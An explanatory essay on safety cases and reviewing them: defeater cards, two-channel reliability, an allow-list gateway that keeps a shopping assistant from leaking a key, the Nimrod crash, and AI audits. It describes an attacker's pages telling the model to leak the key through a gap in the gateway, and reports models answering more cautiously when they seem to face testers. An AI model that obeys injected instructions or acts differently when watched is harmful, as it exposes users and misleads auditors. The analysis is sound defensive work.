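A reviewer without a list of common mistakes will probably look for familiar ones. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters collected from published safety arguments into seven broad categories. One covers faulty reasoning, such as concluding that a drone's battery is healthy because it has never had a fault. Another covers changes in the setting, such as wind strong enough to drain the battery early. A third covers poor evidence, such as tests of the drone's maximum wind speed that left out turbulence.

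The same group found that engineers often record a doubt too briefly for anyone else to assess it. Some published defeaters amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". In response, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 requirements for recording a defeater, and designed a standard form around six questions. A card for the assistant's crash reports might look like this:

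| Question | What the card records | Entry for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The claim in doubt, the problem and who or what found it | Crash reports may give the key another route out. An engineer noticed this in a supplier's manual. |
| Why? | The reasoning, its assumptions and how serious the problem is | The trial would have missed this if the assistant never crashed. One report could reveal a key. |
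| Who? | The expertise of the people involved, and any automated tools | A network engineer, with no automated search |
| When? | What triggers the problem, how often, and at what stage | Any crash during a task, in testing or in use |
| Where? | The part of the system and the conditions | The error-reporting software on every server |
| How? | The remedy, its limits and the risk that remains | Turn the reports off and check after each update. An update could turn them back on before the check. |

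A later reviewer can check what the card records. In the researchers' example, a drone combines several sensors to detect nearby aircraft, and its safety argument relied on the assumption that the combination would be more reliable than any one sensor. The card records that combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their shared errors, and that the proposed remedy is not available on every drone.

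A developer can complete many cards without looking for the worst problems. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer documents minor doubts and omits serious ones to make the case look well tested. They have tried the cards on a drone and on a program made of DNA molecules, but have not yet studied whether the cards help reviewers find more mistakes.

### A tested system with a backup that may be perfect

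Engineers usually cannot multiply the failure rates of two tested systems to estimate how often both will fail together, because an input that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that when one system is simple enough that it might have no faults, engineers can multiply the other system's failure rate by the probability that the simple one has a fault.

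The idea came from work on the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim that so much software was free of faults. It was therefore required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 *demands*, the occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The backup has fixed wiring, does much less, and does not depend on software, so engineers might reasonably believe that its design has no faults.

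Littlewood and Rushby call the backup "perfect" if it would never fail in a dangerous way, however long it ran. Let *p*ᴬ be the probability that the main system fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *p*ᴮ the probability that the backup is *not* perfect. Their proof has three steps:

1. The reactor fails to shut down only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect, because a perfect backup would have shut it down.
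2. An imperfect backup might still work on most demands. To be cautious, assume that it fails whenever the main system does.
3. The backup's design is either perfect or imperfect before any demand arrives. If *p*ᴬ is known, learning that the backup is imperfect gives no information about whether the main system will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

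The result is:

P(both systems fail on a demand) ≤ *p*ᴬ × *p*ᴮ

If the main system fails on one demand in 1,000, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the backup is imperfect, the chance that both fail on the same demand is at most one in 100,000. The 1 per cent means that if engineers built many backups for the same purpose in the same way, about one in 100 would contain a dangerous fault. It is not the share of emergencies in which the backup fails.

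The result depends on several conditions:

- **Either system must be able to prevent the failure alone.** A shared sensor, or a shared misunderstanding of what counts as an emergency, could disable both.
- **"Perfect" has to mean free of dangerous failures.** A valid proof is not enough, because the specification may be wrong. The proof is evidence that helps engineers estimate *p*ᴮ.
- **The demands used to estimate *p*ᴬ must be like those in real operation.** The estimate comes from random testing, with the usual limits.
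- **The backup must have a clean record in its final checks.** A single failure shows that it is imperfect, and the engineers have to replace it.

Nobody knows *p*ᴬ and *p*ᴮ exactly, and doubts about them can be linked. If the main system fails a test, an assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both systems. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability *C* that some common cause makes both fail:

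P(both fail) ≤ *C* + *p*ᴬ × *p*ᴮ

They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C*, the lowest that British nuclear guidance recommends. The total for the reactor then doubles to about two in 100,000. If engineers improved both systems until *p*ᴬ and *p*ᴮ were each one in 10,000, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but *C* would keep the total at about one in 100,000. Beyond a certain point, engineers gain more by looking for shared weaknesses than by improving either system.

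Another method gives a level of confidence that the product of *p*ᴬ and *p*ᴮ is below some bound, instead of a single probability. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Someone who is 95 per cent confident that *p*ᴬ is below one in 10,000, and 90 per cent confident that *p*ᴮ is too, can be at least 85 per cent confident that both systems fail together on fewer than one demand in 100 million.

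A backup also has to check that the system as a whole is safe. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two fuel control computers. The one in charge was producing correct commands for the pumps, but a fault in it kept the commands from reaching them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer did not pass on its alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check a condition taken from the safety case, such as enough fuel in each tank, because a component can meet its own requirements while the aircraft is in danger.

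### The shopping assistant with an allow-list on every route

In its original safety case, the developer of the shopping assistant used an allow-list only in the ordering tool. It relied on tests to show that replies did not leak the key, and on reviews and searches to show that the logs did not. Suppose the developer now runs the model on its own servers and puts a gateway between them and the outside world. The gateway is a separate program that lets data out only to the shop's ordering address and to the user who set the task. Another machine, which never holds the key, downloads the product pages the user chose.

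The developer now also keeps the logs on its own servers instead of sending them to an outside company. It displays replies as plain text on a page that loads nothing from other addresses, so an image link can no longer carry the key to an attacker.

These changes make much of the original test evidence unnecessary, including the 10 million or so clean tasks needed to support the limit on leaks through replies. The developer no longer has to show that the model resists prompt injections, or that a search of the logs would recognise a key in an unfamiliar code, because the gateway's decision doesn't depend on either. But it now has to support some claims that the original case did not contain:

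| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The list is correct, and only the developer can change it | Two people review the list and the permissions | Someone adds an address to fix an urgent fault |
| The gateway blocks every other address, including redirects and name lookups | A proof about its code, and a check that the servers run that code | The proof leaves out some kind of connection |
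| All data leaving the servers goes through the gateway | A map of the network, and attempts to connect around the gateway | A software update opens a new connection |
| The reply page contacts no other address | A browser security setting, and tests in every supported browser | A browser ignores the setting, or the user copies the key somewhere |

The ordering tool now accepts only a product number and a quantity from the model, to keep the key out of order notes. The shop's computers could still leak the key, and the safety case should state that it does not cover this.

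Suppose reviewers think there is a 1 per cent chance that each of the four claims in the table is false. Adding these doubts gives at most a 4 per cent chance that the barrier has a hole. The developer can then treat the barrier as the backup that may be perfect, and the assistant behind it as the tested system. To keep the chance of a leak below one in a million tasks, it needs:

*p*ᴬ < (1 / 1,000,000) / 0.04 = 1 / 40,000

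Here *p*ᴬ is the share of tasks in which the assistant would leak the key without the barrier. By the 3/*n* rule, about 120,000 clean test tasks would support that limit, compared with 3 million for an assistant with no barrier. The developer would run these tests with the gateway set to record messages to harmless dummy addresses instead of blocking them, since blocking would hide the assistant's failures. The calculation is rough because the test limit holds with 95 per cent confidence, the 1 per cent figures are judgements, and a common cause of failure would add to the total.

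An attacker weakens the independence assumption much more because, unlike an emergency at a nuclear plant, an attacker searches for faults in the backup. Step 3 of the proof requires that a hole in the barrier give no information about whether the assistant will fail on a particular task. But an attacker who finds a hole will write pages that tell the model to use it. The assistant will then fail more often when the barrier is imperfect, so multiplying the two probabilities is no longer justified.

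In the worst case, the attacker has a page that makes the model try to send the key every time. For that page *p*ᴬ is 1, and the limit rises from one in a million to 4 per cent. The 4 per cent is the chance that the barrier has a hole, not the share of customers who lose their keys. If the hole exists, everyone who uses the malicious page could lose theirs. The 120,000 clean tests do not reduce that risk, so the developer should put most of its effort into checking the barrier.

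A good reviewer might also ask why the model needs the key at all. The ordering tool could add it after the model has written the order. A prompt injection could not then make the model reveal the key, because the model would never have received it. A flaw in the gateway would matter much less, though the developer would need to show that the shop's responses and error messages do not return the key to the model. A reviewer who checked only whether the existing argument is valid would miss this improvement.

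### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

The fire probably needed no enemy action or unusual event. Haddon-Cave (2017) explained in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that fuel leaked onto a pipe that could reach 400 degrees. Design changes from the 1960s onwards had put fuel and hot pipes close together, and the aircraft had a history of leaks. The fire started in a compartment that the crew could not reach and that had no fire-extinguishing system.

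BAE Systems drew up the safety case with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team, and another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave found that few of the people who flew or maintained the Nimrod at its home base knew the safety case existed, and that none of them had helped to write it. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40 per cent of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, had not been properly dealt with.

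Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was evidence of safety, but conditions had changed while it was being built up. The aircraft were older, the air force was using them more heavily, and the aircraft in this case caught fire after refuelling in mid-air. A reviewer could have raised these changes as an undercutting defeater, and the history of leaks near hot pipes as a rebutting one. Under the rule Barrett and colleagues applied, any one of the unresolved risks would have left the top-level claim unsupported.

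Haddon-Cave lists seven factors, spanning three decades, that contributed to the fire, including the design, poor maintenance of ageing aircraft, and budget cuts. The safety case did not cause the fire, but he considers it the best opportunity to discover the danger, and says that such documents had "lulled people into a sense of false security".

Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", so that their writers would start from the dangers instead of assuming safety. He also wanted them to be short, written by the organisation responsible, and based on the knowledge of the people who operate and maintain the equipment. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including his new approach to safety cases.

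### Do safety cases reward advocacy?

Some critics think Nimrod revealed a fault in the method itself. The best known is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose papers on the subject include *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, she objects that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to ignore evidence that it isn't. She also objects that engineers often write the case after they have finished the design, when serious changes are expensive. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes the result as a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments instead of making the system safer.

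Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has raised a similar concern about AI companies. He worries that writing a safety case will distort researchers' judgement by getting them into the habit of arguing that a model is safe. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025), he also doubts that companies will produce strong cases for AI that outperforms the best human experts. Such a case would have to address theft of the model, hidden aims the model may have, and insiders who might use it to seize power. A company that cannot meet that standard but still has to submit something has an obvious reason to submit a weaker argument that looks similar.

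Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who have worked on safety cases at York, accept part of this criticism. They consider confirmation bias a credible risk, but reject the assumption that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* replies that a good case must also examine why the system might be unsafe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* adds that an explicit argument helps outsiders find shortcomings in a developer's assessment.

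Barrett and colleagues go further and accept that the people who write a case will be biased. They compare them to a defence lawyer, who argues one side while a prosecutor argues the other. The team writing the case would first look for weaknesses itself. Experts elsewhere in the company would then challenge the case, followed by outsiders such as testing organisations, government agencies and independent researchers. The team would revise the argument after each round. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system that discovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved credited the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

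The comparison with a court leaves out the prosecutor's power to obtain evidence that the defence would prefer to withhold, and the judge or jury who decides who is right. When an AI company controls both the evidence and the decision, its challengers have neither that power nor an independent judge. The Nimrod safety case failed even though it had an independent adviser.

Reviewers can also check the paperwork without assessing the safety argument. At Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector complained that auditors chased "paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave found the same weakness in military audits. Searching for defeaters is therefore a good answer to the charge of advocacy only if the challengers can see the underlying evidence, examine the argument as well as the paperwork, and delay or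 stop the project when they find a serious fault.

### Who can review AI safety cases now

Some reviewers work inside the companies, as OpenAI's guidelines for training runs propose. They may have good access, but judging their own employer's case puts them under pressure. Government institutes and independent testing organisations face less of this pressure, but they usually depend on the developer for access to its unreleased models and internal records.

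Outside auditors are another possible source of review. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a September 2026 *Scientific American* article, Krywko reports growing demand for them as independent checks on the companies that build the most powerful models. But no standard exists for a rigorous audit, so auditors will have to develop many of their own methods.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can properly check the work done in that role.

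An auditor might need the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the company's internal test results, red-team records and incident reports. Chiodo thinks access to staff matters most, and argues that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none. A reviewer can learn from a document that an emergency procedure exists, but may need to talk to the engineer on duty to find out whether anyone would use it.

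On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Chiodo and Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, warn that evaluators who work and socialise with employees may become reluctant to criticise them. Anthropic would also keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from published findings. Amodei says it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, but Edwards still expects decisions about what to remove to be political and commercial.

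Even with full access, an auditor's tests may mislead. Krywko describes an experiment by Transluce, an independent AI laboratory, in which researchers gave frontier models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The differences were small on average, but they are an undercutting defeater for any claim that a model will treat customers as it treats its testers. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they recognised the person, which let researchers notice, but newer models no longer mention it.

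Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real use does not reveal new problems before they happen.

Auditors could avoid this difficulty for some claims about the software around a model. The shopping assistant's gateway, for example, blocks the same addresses regardless of who the model thinks is asking. But an auditor who could read only the gateway's code could not tell whether all the assistant's traffic passed through it. To check that, the auditor would need access to the network settings of the servers that customers use, and permission to check again after the next update.
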